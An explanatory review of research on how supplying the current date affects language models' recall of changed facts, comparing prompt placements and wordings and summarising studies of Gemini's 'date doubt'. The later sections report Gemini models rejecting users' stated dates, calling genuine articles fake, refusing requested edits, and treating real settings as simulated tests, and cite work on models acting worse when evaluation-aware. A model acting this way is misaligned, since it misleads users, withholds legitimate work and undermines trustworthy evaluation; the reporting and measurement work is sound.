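In an early experiment, stating the date lowered accuracy. In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) kept training a 737-million-parameter T5 model on each month's changes to Wikipedia, then put "As of May 2023," in front of the test questions. When a question asked for a date, the model tended to give the one in the prefix. This result is weak evidence about current chat models. The model answered only a few percent of questions correctly even without the prefix, and the prefix appeared only at test time, so the model had no practice in treating it as background. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built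 on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, also notes that the experiment was about continued pretraining, not prompting deployed models. Developers now routinely put dates in system prompts, and OLMo 2's jump from 50.7% to 94.6% suggests that a little practice with such a line can make a large difference.

*Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that a year in a question can steer what a model recalls. It identifies attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that respond to phrases such as "In 2004". Disabling these heads made models worse at recalling facts tied to a particular time, but not at recalling facts that stay the same.

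The most favourable figures for stating a date come from Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from the database Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. One example is the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France in 2012. For each change, they asked four base models who holds the office, and then who held it as of a date within the newer person's term. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two names, rather than having it write an answer.

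They then picked out the conflict cases, in which the model preferred the older name without a date and the newer one with it, and gave the newer one a reasonable probability. Each model had between 101 and 596 of these. Putting a shorter cue, "In [year]:", before the question also made the newer name more probable in 61% to 81% of these cases. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%.

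The effect of the date shows up late in the network. Hossain and colleagues copied one layer's activations at the question's last token from the run with the date into the run without it. At the best layer, which was in the upper part of each model, this alone switched the preferred name in 72% to 85% of conflict cases.

These percentages depend heavily on how the conflict cases were selected. Each was a case in which a date had already worked, so a second date cue was likely to work too. The comparison with the instruction favours the date for the same reason. Over all 8,746 records, the "as of" date made much less difference. The table shows both results, and the results when the models wrote their own answers to held-out conflict cases.

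| Model | Newer name more probable, all records: no date → date | Newer name restored by "In [year]:", conflict cases | Newer name in written answers, conflict cases: no date → date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 47.0% → 47.5% | 61% | 3% → 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 45.6% → 47.6% | 78% | 21% → 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 49.7% | 79% | 0% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.0% → 50.5% | 81% | 5% → 1% |

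Across all records, the gain is between 0.5 and 4.5 percentage points. Llama switched to the newer name in 7.3% of records and away from it in about 2.8%. The gain is small partly because many of the offices are obscure. Stating the date cannot help a model produce a name it never learned, and even with the date, the models gave the newer name a reasonable probability in only 28% to 66% of records.

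The written answers are an imperfect test because base models often don't answer the question. When asked for Sri Lanka's head of state, one replied that it is the President. Still, developers care about what a model writes, and stating the date improved the written answers of two models and worsened those of the other two.

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested models closer to the chat models in ordinary use. Their benchmark, evolveQA, has questions about facts that changed repeatedly in cloud-computing announcements from Amazon and Microsoft and in the World Health Organization's disease outbreak reports. One question is how many Amazon regions support a search service called Kendra, and the answer went from 4 to 5 to 7. They put the questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google, and counted an answer as correct only if it was the latest one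 before that model's cutoff.

The models wrote an outdated answer to between 23% and 55% of the questions. In many of these cases the weights probably contained the newer fact, because models that gave an outdated answer still picked the current one from a list 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the subject, though some of those picks will have been lucky guesses. Adding a "current date" to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of only 0.9 points over the 36 combinations of model and subject, with changes ranging from −4.5 to +4.7, even though a date might be expected to help models give the newer facts already in their weights.

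Individual changes of that size mean little. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini lost 4.5 points on the outbreak questions, which is seven answers out of 156, and adding any line to a prompt can change that many. The Amazon questions are more informative because accuracy rose for 11 of the 12 models and stayed the same for the other, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. Naming the product and property in the question helped more, by up to 11 points. Vague questions seem to hinder these models more than a missing date does.

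The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. When a model has learned both the old and the new fact, prefers the old one and responds to dates, adding a date usually gets it to give the new one. These cases make up a small share of questions about changing facts, so the average gain is a few points at most. Developers can measure how much a date helps more accurately on a full set of questions than on known failures that a date has already fixed, which will give a figure like 80%.

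Both studies also used dates from before the models' cutoffs, or within the term of someone who took office by 2024, because they were testing knowledge that the models might already have. In deployment, the date is usually later than the cutoff. If a fact changed after the cutoff, the new fact isn't in the model's weights, so stating the date can't bring it up. At best, the date can prompt the model to say that its answer may be out of date. Asked in December 2026 who runs a company, a model with a January cutoff could name the chief executive and add that this was true in January. Nakshatri and colleagues scored only whether an answer matched the latest fact, so their results don't show whether a date makes models add such a warning.

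## Where to put the date: system prompt, question, earlier turn or tool result

Most experiments that test whether a model chooses an old fact or a newer one put the date in a single place. *ViAdminShift*, the Vietnamese benchmark, compares several places using the same date and the same questions. Phan Binh Nguyen Lam and Nguyen Thai Anh built it around Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. A model trained on text from before and after the reform may have learned both the old and new divisions, and a date can affect which it uses.

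### A benchmark built on one reform

The correct answers come from a table in which Vietnam's statistics office lists the old units that make up each new one. Lam and Anh checked it against an independently built mapping, which agreed on 10,564 of the table's 10,565 pairs, and settled the disagreements by reading the official resolutions. They used fixed templates, rather than a language model, to turn the table into 7,995 questions.

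One question is which province Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, belongs to. The answer was Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu until the end of June 2025 and has been Ho Chi Minh City since then. The benchmark stores both answers, so its scoring program can separate outdated answers from ones that were never right. It also includes a set of unchanged facts about places the reform did not affect.

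For their main comparison, Lam and Anh asked each question in three versions that differ only in their opening words. One has no opening phrase, one begins "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units", and one begins "As of" followed by a month and year after that reorganisation. The version that names the reorganisation tests whether a model knows about it. A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of 80 places whose old province had become part of one with a different name.

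Mentioning the reform can also lead a model to guess. Three models that failed the test, including MiniMax-M3, gave no correct answers without an opening phrase but got 19% to 43% right when the question mentioned a reorganisation, probably by picking a plausible neighbouring province. With only a date, they got only 1% to 8% right, so the date gives a better estimate of how much a model can recall.

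The scoring program sorts answers by whether they name only the new province, only the old one, or both. Old-only answers are the most harmful, because nothing in them warns the user that they are outdated. To check the program, Lam and Anh each labelled 200 answers without seeing its labels, and agreed with it on 93% and 92%. Most of the mismatches involved answers with both names. The program uses the name that comes first, but a long explanation can start with the old province and conclude with the new one.

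### Models that know the reform but use the old map

At least 20 of the 67 models that Lam and Anh tested knew about the reform. Three other runs had too many empty answers to be included. When the question had no date, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the places. These 14 gave only the old province in 14% to 100% of their answers. The range is wide mainly because some Claude models often named both provinces. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers.

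The other six gave only the new province in 24% to 55% of cases. Meta's Muse-Glimmer had the highest rate, but its chat template adds today's date, so it received a date even in the version that was meant to omit it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came next, at about half.

Adding only "As of" and a month brought six models to 100%. The share of answers giving only the old province fell to 19% or less for 18 of the 20 models, but was 54% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 62% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku gave only the new province in 20% of its answers with the date and in 78% when the question named the reform. With reasoning on, the date alone raised this share to 94%, so Haiku needed some reasoning to connect the date to the changed map.

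An old-only answer is not always a mistake about the present, because a question that mentions an abolished district can reasonably be read as asking about an old address. To test this, Lam and Anh asked about wards by their current names and left out the district. For the 120 names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave the old province 82% of the time, so it uses the old map by default. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, which suggests that they had earlier been matching their answers to the old address in the question.

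Adding the date with either opening phrase lowered the scores of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by 18 to 21 points on wards in provinces that had kept their names, because the models assigned some of these wards to a neighbouring province. A phrase such as "As of" may imply that something has changed.

### The same date in different places

In the placement experiment, the question left out the old province, so a model had to recall it rather than copy it. Lam and Anh used 80 addresses and started with a plain system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), to which they added "Today is" followed by a date after the reform. They also tried putting that sentence in the question, and using "as of" either at the start of the question or as an instruction in the system prompt. In other conditions, the date came from an earlier turn of the conversation or from a clock tool.

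The table gives the share of old-only answers for the main placements. Not every model ran in every condition.

| Where the date was | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; Claude Opus 4.7, 31%; Claude Sonnet 5.5, 19% | GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 70–78%; GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer, 29–49%; Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, at most 10% |
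| "As of" at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1% | 0% for seven of eight models; Muse-Glimmer, 31% |
| Earlier turn or completed clock call | 69–99% | GPT-6-Luna, 29%, when told to call the clock |

With reasoning off, putting the date in the system prompt, the usual placement, did little for most models. Putting it in the question with "as of" instead lowered the rate of old-only answers for all eight models tested both ways. The drop was 74 points for GPT-6 but only 8 for Tencent's HY4, which could be chance. Reasoning made the date in the question much more effective, but GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave mostly old-only answers when the date was in the system prompt.

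Claude Opus 5.5 is a special case because, with reasoning on and the date in the system prompt, almost none of its answers named only the old province, but 96% named both provinces with the old one first. A person reading such an answer learns about the change, but software that extracts the first name would store the outdated province.

Both the placement and the wording contributed. With reasoning off, moving the same "Today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question lowered old-only answers by 14 to 76 points in six of the eight models. The "as of" instruction helped only three models when it was in the system prompt, and it made GPT-5.6-Terra worse by 12 points. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that putting a year before the question worked far better than an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact.

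A date in the system prompt can still have a strong effect. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, every model gave old-only answers to at least 80% of the questions that included the old province. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 gave old-only answers to only 6% of the same questions. Removing the lines about the cutoff and today's date from Muse-Glimmer's template cut its correct answers from 55% to 9%. Its developer had presumably trained it with those lines, and the OLMo 2 copy fine-tuned with a year line also responded much better to one.

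Lam and Anh gave six models a clock tool, with reasoning off and no instruction to use it. Five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions but gave the old province every time. When the conversation already contained a finished clock call or an earlier message with the date, 69% to 99% of answers still gave only the old province. GPT-6-Luna mostly used the date only when reasoning was on and it was told to call the tool.

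They also had DeepSeek rewrite each question with the date in mind before another model answered it. All six answering models then gave fewer old-only answers. However, DeepSeek wrote the old province into 7 of the 80 questions as fact, and accuracy on unchanged places fell by 8 to 12 points. Adding a fixed phrase avoids the first problem.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Lam and Anh designed the placement experiment after seeing their main results, and they ran each condition once. They treat its 80 addresses as roughly 24 independent cases, because all the wards of an old province moved to the same new province. They calculate that a result of 0 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and that an experiment with 80 addresses can detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

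When Lam and Anh repeated the dated and undated questions three times with four models, overall rates differed by up to 10 points between runs. Adding the plain system prompt, which contains no information about time, changed one result by as much as 45 points. Part of any change after adding a date may therefore come simply from changing the prompt, as in the experiments on irrelevant dates.

The advantage of putting the date in the question is still probably real for most models. The main placements were repeated on six models, with reasoning off, using 300 addresses from all 29 provinces that had lost their names. An "as of" date in the question again beat today's date in the system prompt for all six, by 12 to 76 points. But the evidence comes from one reform, one language, one post-reform date and template questions, and real users word their questions less neatly.

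Many models reasoned even when the request turned reasoning off, so Lam and Anh classified answers by whether the reply contained reasoning text or used many more tokens than its visible length could explain. A developer who relies on the setting may mistake an effect of hidden reasoning for an effect of the date's position.

### Setting the present or limiting the question

Lam and Anh suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish the current date, while a date in the question may define the period the answer should cover. If "Today is 5 December 2026" comes before a question that mentions an abolished district, the date doesn't rule out an answer based on the old map. The question "As of December 2026, which province is this ward in?" does rule it out, because it specifies the date for which the answer must be correct. This explanation fits the results for "as of" but doesn't explain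 why "Today is" also worked better in the question.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, showed how a year in a question can select an answer. They gave unfinished sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They blocked the connections that carry information from the year to later words, one group at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right club fell.

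Blocking the connection from the year to the player's name did the most damage in the early and middle layers, while blocking its connection to the last word of the sentence did the most damage from the middle layers onwards. The year therefore affects the answer both by changing how the model represents the player and by acting directly on the choice of the next word.

The date's effect on the activations at the name was specific to the person. Copying the activations at the end of the name from a 2010 sentence into a 2020 sentence made the person's 2010 club more likely and his 2020 club less likely, with little effect on his other clubs. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other people, had at most about a quarter of this effect.

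These results make it plausible that "as of" in a question picks out the facts from a given period. They don't explain why a date in the system prompt works less well, because that date also comes before the name and the same connections are available. Niwa and colleagues tested only sentences that began with the year, and only facts that the models already recalled correctly for both years.

An experiment on a different task supports the distinction more directly. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a stored conversation in which a user had booked, for example, a medical check-up for 6 May. The user returns on 5 June and asks, in Chinese, how to plan the evening. A good answer doesn't tell the user to fast for the check-up or assume that the check-up took place.

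When the date came before the user's request, 11 of 62 answers still treated the event as upcoming a month after it happened. When the request asked for advice as of a named date, none of the 69 answers did. Both dates were in the user's message, which suggests that the wording caused the difference. The comparison is rough because the two sets of answers do not match exactly.

The experiment also gave a better result for clock tools than *ViAdminShift* did. Four of the five models reasoned before answering, and these four called the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the request had no date. It is more obvious that the date matters in a request containing the word "tonight" than in a question about a ward's province. But even after getting the correct date from the clock, the models treated a past event as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. They had usually concluded in their reasoning that the date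 had passed, but their final answers didn't reflect this.

Su and colleagues then compared three ways of supplying the missing information, using pairs of answers to the same case. The figures cover events from one or four months earlier.

| Information supplied | Answers treating the event as upcoming, before → after | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's request | 71 → 28 | 118 |
| Clock result inserted before the answer | 73 → 32 | 124 |
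| Both dates, and whether the event has passed | 73 → 0 | 123 |

The baseline in every row is a request without a date, though the model can call a clock. Inserting a clock result helped about as much as putting the date in the request, partly because one model almost never called the clock itself. Doing the comparison for the model eliminated the error, but 54% of the resulting answers contained words associated with completion that might imply the user had attended. That count includes cautious mentions, so the share of answers with a wrong assumption is lower.

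The two studies probably disagree about tool results because they gave models different tasks. In the study by Su and colleagues, the old information was in the conversation with its date attached, and the model had to notice that the date had passed. In *ViAdminShift*, the model had to choose between two facts in its weights, usually without reasoning. The scheduling results also come from small samples of synthetic conversations, and 13 of 48 cases got different verdicts across repeated runs.

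### Whether the user's message is generally the better place

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions in 14 open models, found that whether the system prompt carries more authority than the user's message, as developers often expect, depends on the model. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed an instruction placed first in the system message over later lines in most decided conflicts. In tasks with tools, models followed that instruction less often than the same text placed first in a labelled user message. When two lines in the same message conflicted, every model usually followed the first.

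Moving a date into the question changes the role of the message containing it and its distance from the question, among other things, and *ViAdminShift* did not separate these changes. A date is also not an instruction that competes with another instruction, so the finding is more useful as a warning against expecting the system prompt to dominate than as an explanation.

For some instructions, the better position depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same block of 160 rules for an essay either in the system prompt or before the task in the user's message. Compared with the system prompt, putting the rules in the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The advantage of putting dates in the user's message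 was far more consistent, but this variation is a good reason to repeat the comparison on the model in use.

### How to word the date

Few studies compare wordings of the date itself. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) compares them on the task of working out when a news event happened. The researchers put different dates before a headline, as in "It is 13 April 2022", and took the date that made the whole text most probable as the model's answer. They tried many formats on a tenth of their 8,000 events, using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

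| Format | Correct year | Average of year, month and day scores |
|---|---|---|
| It is 13 April, 2022. [event] | 31.5% | 12.3% |
| It is April 13, 2022. [event] | 31.5% | 12.2% |
| On April 13, 2022, [event] | 26.9% | 10.6% |
| 2022-04-13: [event] | 26.7% | 10.0% |

The order of day and month made almost no difference. A full sentence beginning "It is" did slightly better than "On" or a bare numerical date, but by less than five points even for the year. Herel and colleagues chose the best format for their benchmark, but their results are weak evidence for what to write in a prompt, because the models were small and the task was to date an event rather than to use today's date.

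The comparison of "Today is" and "as of" in *ViAdminShift* is more relevant to questions about the present. The word "currently" can also work without any date. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 92% to 100% of answers, about the same as with the date. This presumably works only when the model already assumes a current date later than the change.

### Choosing a placement

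If a model may know both the old and new versions of a fact, the best-supported choice is to put "As of [month and year]," at the start of the question and leave reasoning on. The application can add the phrase to the user's text before sending it. It should skip questions that already name a period, since "As of December 2026" could contradict a question about 2019. The developer should compare the model's answers with and without the phrase on facts that have not changed.

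Keeping today's date in the system prompt as well is reasonable, because it tells the model what "today" and "last week" mean in every later turn. Models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 use it well. A date given only in an earlier turn is a poor substitute, because it may be out of date and most models in *ViAdminShift* disregarded it. If the application relies on a clock tool, the system prompt should tell the model when to call it. For deadlines and appointments, ordinary software can compare the dates and state the result, adding that what happened is unknown.

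Putting the date in the user's message can also reduce costs. Providers charge less for text at the start of a request that they have recently processed. Spring (2025), the maker of a framework for Java applications, explains that Anthropic's version of this caching requires an exact match from the beginning. A time at the top of the system prompt changes with every request, so nothing after it can match. A date without the time changes only once a day, and a date in the newest message leaves the text before it unchanged.

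These recommendations concern facts already in the model's weights. For a genuine report of a post-cutoff event, the date only needs to establish that the event is not in the future, and a line in the system prompt may be enough. Neither *ViAdminShift* nor Su and colleagues tested this, so a developer who wants a model to accept recent news should test both placements on genuine and fabricated reports before choosing one.

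## Checking whether the model believes the date

A model can treat the date it is given as false, no matter where the developer puts it. Most published reports of this concern Google's Gemini models.

### Open denial and silent doubt

A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, gives a clear example of a model openly rejecting the date it was given. In April 2025, a user working on a script with Gemini 2.5 noticed a remark in its reasoning that the 2025 dates in the output were far in the future, probably because the clock on the user's machine was wrong. The user told the model that the date was 3 April 2025. The model's reasoning compared this with an "internal clock", which it does not have, and included a typing error as the most likely explanation and the possibility that the user might be testing it. The model answered that the date was 3 April 2024.

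Others in the thread had similar trouble. One showed the model a picture from a security camera and was told that the year was wrong. After a long exchange, the model still treated April 2024 as the present and the user as someone sending information from 2025. Several contributors pointed out that Google AI Studio, where developers try out Gemini models, gives a model no tools by default, so the model could not look up the date.

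The problem persisted in January 2026, when raoul, in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, described showing a model in AI Studio a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes raoul wanted.

Gemini 3 also openly denied what year it was in a dispute with Andrej Karpathy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Karpathy's full account in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When Karpathy sent the model articles and images from 2025, it accused him of generating them with AI and pointed out supposed signs of fakery in genuine Wikipedia entries. Karpathy thought he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, and later noticed that he had left the search tool off.

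The newsletter case in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* was different because Gemini 3 had the right date but still edited nonfiction as fiction. Alice Blair, who writes the newsletter, reports that the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 treated that date as being in the future and tried to reconcile it with "real-world (2023-2024) papers". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as fictional. The editing suggestions Blair received did not reveal any of this.

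Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, found the same split between reasoning and answer in Gemini 3.0 Pro. On 12 February 2026, he asked it several questions about current events and read its reasoning each time. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who leads the US Department of War, but its reasoning had called the search results a sign of "alternate reality or satire" because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. When he asked about the leading language models, the reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative.

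In another of Kaufman's examples, the supplied date increased the model's doubt. He asked about the vice president hosting a podcast episode from the White House. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. It cited the date in the prompt as further evidence, although a date line should make clear that recent events are possible. The model then planned to answer as if the data were current reality.

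| Model and setting | Where the date came from | Where the doubt appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 in AI Studio, April 2025 | User's message | Reasoning and answer | Gave the year as 2024 |
| Gemini 3 before release, search off | User's messages and articles | Answer | Called the evidence fake |
| Model in AI Studio, January 2026 | Picture of a log | Answer | Tried to correct the date |
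| Gemini 3 Pro, Blair's newsletter | System prompt | Reasoning only | Ordinary editing suggestions |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kaufman's questions | Prompt and search results | Reasoning only | Nearly always a reasonable answer |

The model's doubt about the date spoiled its answer in the first three cases, where the date came from the user or a document, but not in the last two, where the date was in the prompt. This suggests that a date in the prompt can determine how a model answers even when its reasoning rejects the date. Five anecdotes about different versions of Gemini are weak evidence, though, and the last two models may have been better at keeping their confusion out of their answers.

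### What silent doubt costs

Kaufman's main complaint was that Gemini wasted a lot of time and tokens constructing scenarios to explain the date, though it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. Developers usually pay for reasoning tokens, and users have to wait while the model generates them. Turning reasoning down would save some of this time and money, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends a low thinking level for faster responses. That may not be worthwhile for questions about changing facts, because the models in *ViAdminShift* used a date in the question much better with reasoning on.

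There is also a less visible problem, which depends on what the model suspects. In some traces it suspects a mistake, such as a typing error or a wrong clock, and in others it suspects that the whole setting, including the documents, is invented. The earlier Bayesian example, in which a report of a big event the model didn't remember had a probability of 0.9 after the cutoff and 0.15 before it, shows how different these two suspicions are.

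Suppose the model now puts the chance that the supplied date is a mistake at 50% and evaluates the report separately. The probability that the report is genuine is still 0.82, so doubting only the date has little effect. If the model instead puts the chance that the date and all the documents are invented at 50%, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, because a report can be genuine only if the setting is real. Blair says that Gemini 3 often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment at 99% or more. At 99%, the probability that any report is genuine falls below 0.01.

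A model that acted on such an estimate would reject nearly all news. Gemini mostly didn't, because it played along with what it took to be a scenario. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of what it judged to be true. A model that plays along isn't judging whether a report is genuine, so it could repeat a fabricated one just as smoothly. A developer who runs the test of genuine and fabricated reports should keep the model's reasoning and count separately the reports that the model accepts in its answer but calls fictional in its reasoning.

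Playing along with a date may matter more when a model takes actions as well as answering questions. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes Gemini taking undesired actions in tests after reasoning that the environment was contrived, often because it treated the task as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. A model that takes a 2026 date in a real company's calendar as a sign that it is in a simulation could be careless for the same reason. But in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely less often when it suspected an evaluation (24% of episodes) than when it did not (39%). Neither study examined doubt about dates.

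### Measuring date doubt

Asking a model whether it believes the date is a poor test, because a model that is playing along will say yes. Asking whether it is being tested may itself make it suspicious. When Blair gave Gemini 3 an ordinary coding task and asked for the probability that it was in an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%.

In an informal research update of June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested indirectly whether models believe the date. Its benchmark has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another language model checks the reasoning and answer in each response for scepticism that the year is really 2026, and the score is the share of responses in which it finds any. The prompts don't ask the model to discuss the date, so any doubt arises on its own, as it does in ordinary use.

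Because the score combines reasoning and answer, a model that questions the date only in its reasoning counts the same as one that tells the user the document is fake. A developer building a similar test can use separate raters for the reasoning and the answer and report both rates. Recording the number of reasoning tokens also helps. To find out how many the date adds, the developer can run the same document twice, once with a date before the cutoff and once with a recent one. This works best with documents whose content gives no clue to the year, such as minutes of a small meeting.

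Two further sets of documents test the rater and the model. The first set is dated well before the training cutoff. The model should express almost no doubt about these documents, so any doubt the rater finds is probably rater error. The second set is dated years after the supplied current date, such as a report of a 2031 meeting when the supplied date is in December 2026. The model should often express doubt about these documents, and if it never does, it is no longer checking dates.

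The rater needs clear instructions, since models often mention dates without doubting them. It should count "I'll treat this future date as part of the scenario" as doubt, but not "The document is from after my cutoff, so I will rely on it." In a related experiment on 50,000 user prompts, Google DeepMind's researchers warned that many of the cases their automatic raters flagged were probably false positives.

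*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, uses a safeguard that would work here too. A rater who labels an agent as aware of being evaluated must quote the exact words that show it, and software flags any quotation it can't find in the agent's reasoning. The rater sees only the reasoning, so the agent's messages and actions can't influence the label.

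*SayDo* checked its rater of evaluation suspicion against a second rater, built on a different model family, and against a version of the prompt that also counted hedged suspicion. The results agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two raters can make the same mistakes, however, so someone should also label a sample by hand, as Lam and Anh did with 200 answers for *ViAdminShift*.

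A low suspicion score is weak evidence that a model believes the date if its reasoning is hidden. In *SayDo*, OpenAI's models returned reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions. Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries of its reasoning, and the researchers found no suspicion in them, but a summary can leave out a passing doubt. For such models, a developer can measure doubt in the answers and changes in token counts, but can't rule out doubt that the model doesn't express.

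The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. With one response to each of 800 independent prompts, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. To detect a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% probability, a developer needs about 200 prompts per condition, while a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900. Documents written from the same few templates give less precise estimates than the same number of independent documents.

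### Where Gemini's doubt comes from

After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, developers usually put a model through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce answers that score well. Any of these stages could have produced Gemini's doubt. To find out how much the last stage mattered, Google DeepMind's team fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, using Gemini's usual examples. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved very similarly to the released ones, which had also gone through the later stages. The team limits this claim to Gemini and expects that it may not hold for future versions.

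Date doubt followed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash showed it after fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning on that model was not needed to produce the doubt. The team then looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. For comparison, it used Olmo 3, which did not show the doubt after its own fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is a later generation of the open models in the Stanford study of implied years.

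The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and prepared four sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The copies started with the same weights and saw the same prompts, so any difference in doubt had to come from the answers.

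The copy trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date, while the copies trained on Kimi's answers, GLM's answers and Olmo's original answers did not. The more a teacher model doubted the date when the researchers tested it directly, the more its student did, though every student doubted it less than its teacher.

The team next mixed the two sources, choosing Gemini's or Olmo's answer at random for each prompt. Doubt rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The team then replaced particular groups of answers instead of random ones. The most informative group was the answers to the 734 prompts for which either model mentioned a date. The table shows the direction of the results.

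| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date doubt in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Olmo | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts removed | Gemini | Present, almost unchanged |
| Prompts removed | Olmo | Absent, almost unchanged |

The 734 prompts are 7% of the data, but their answers largely determined whether the model doubted the date. If every prompt mattered equally, swapping these answers would have moved the rate by about 7% of the gap between the two extremes. Their influence may also explain the smooth rise in the random mixtures, because when half of all answers come from Gemini, so do about half of the answers that mention dates.

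Surprisingly, removing the 734 prompts from Gemini's set barely helped, so the usual practice of deleting examples of unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data would have failed here. After the deletion, the data contain no examples of how to handle dates, and the model has to generalise from the remaining examples. The team suggests that the model still learns to doubt the date because such doubt is consistent with Gemini's other answers. Replacing the deleted answers with Olmo's gives the model several hundred examples of treating dates normally, which are enough to outweigh the influence of the other examples.

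These experiments also rule out two other explanations. The doubt is not fixed during pretraining, because the same pretrained model lost it when trained on different answers. It is also not subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a model with the same initial weights. Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The remaining explanations are harder to separate. Gemini's other answers may contain very mild doubt that the filter missed, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it should be and adopt the whole character.

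The results are preliminary and come from one student model and a small sample of one company's prompts. The team picked the date group because it guessed that it might matter. Still, swapping answers while keeping the prompts fixed is a strong design, and the finding fits van Adrichem and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning examples largely determine the year a model states.

### Other models and newer ones

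The Google DeepMind team describes date doubt as a trait of Gemini that the other models in its comparison lack. A reader of the team's post quickly tested three open models. Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion) doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (27 billion). The reader gave no figures and asked the team to publish its 800 prompts. This test is a reason to check any model for date doubt, but it provides too little evidence to rank them. Some Llama models have also called a supplied date invalid, in connection with the line that states their cutoff.

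The newest Gemini model the team tested for date doubt is 3.1 Pro. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only to a small group of early testers, as Wright (2026) reported in *Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model*. No one has published a rate of date doubt for Argon. It may not have the doubt, since the experiments show that a few hundred examples are enough to remove it. It could equally have inherited the doubt through fine-tuning data that an older Gemini wrote.

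### Suspicion, defence or imitation

Blair's explanation is that Google trained Gemini 3 too heavily on evaluations with reinforcement learning. A model that has seen many artificial tasks may come to expect that any situation is artificial, and if that expectation raised its test scores, Google would have had no reason to remove it. The traces often mention tests and simulations, which is consistent with this explanation.

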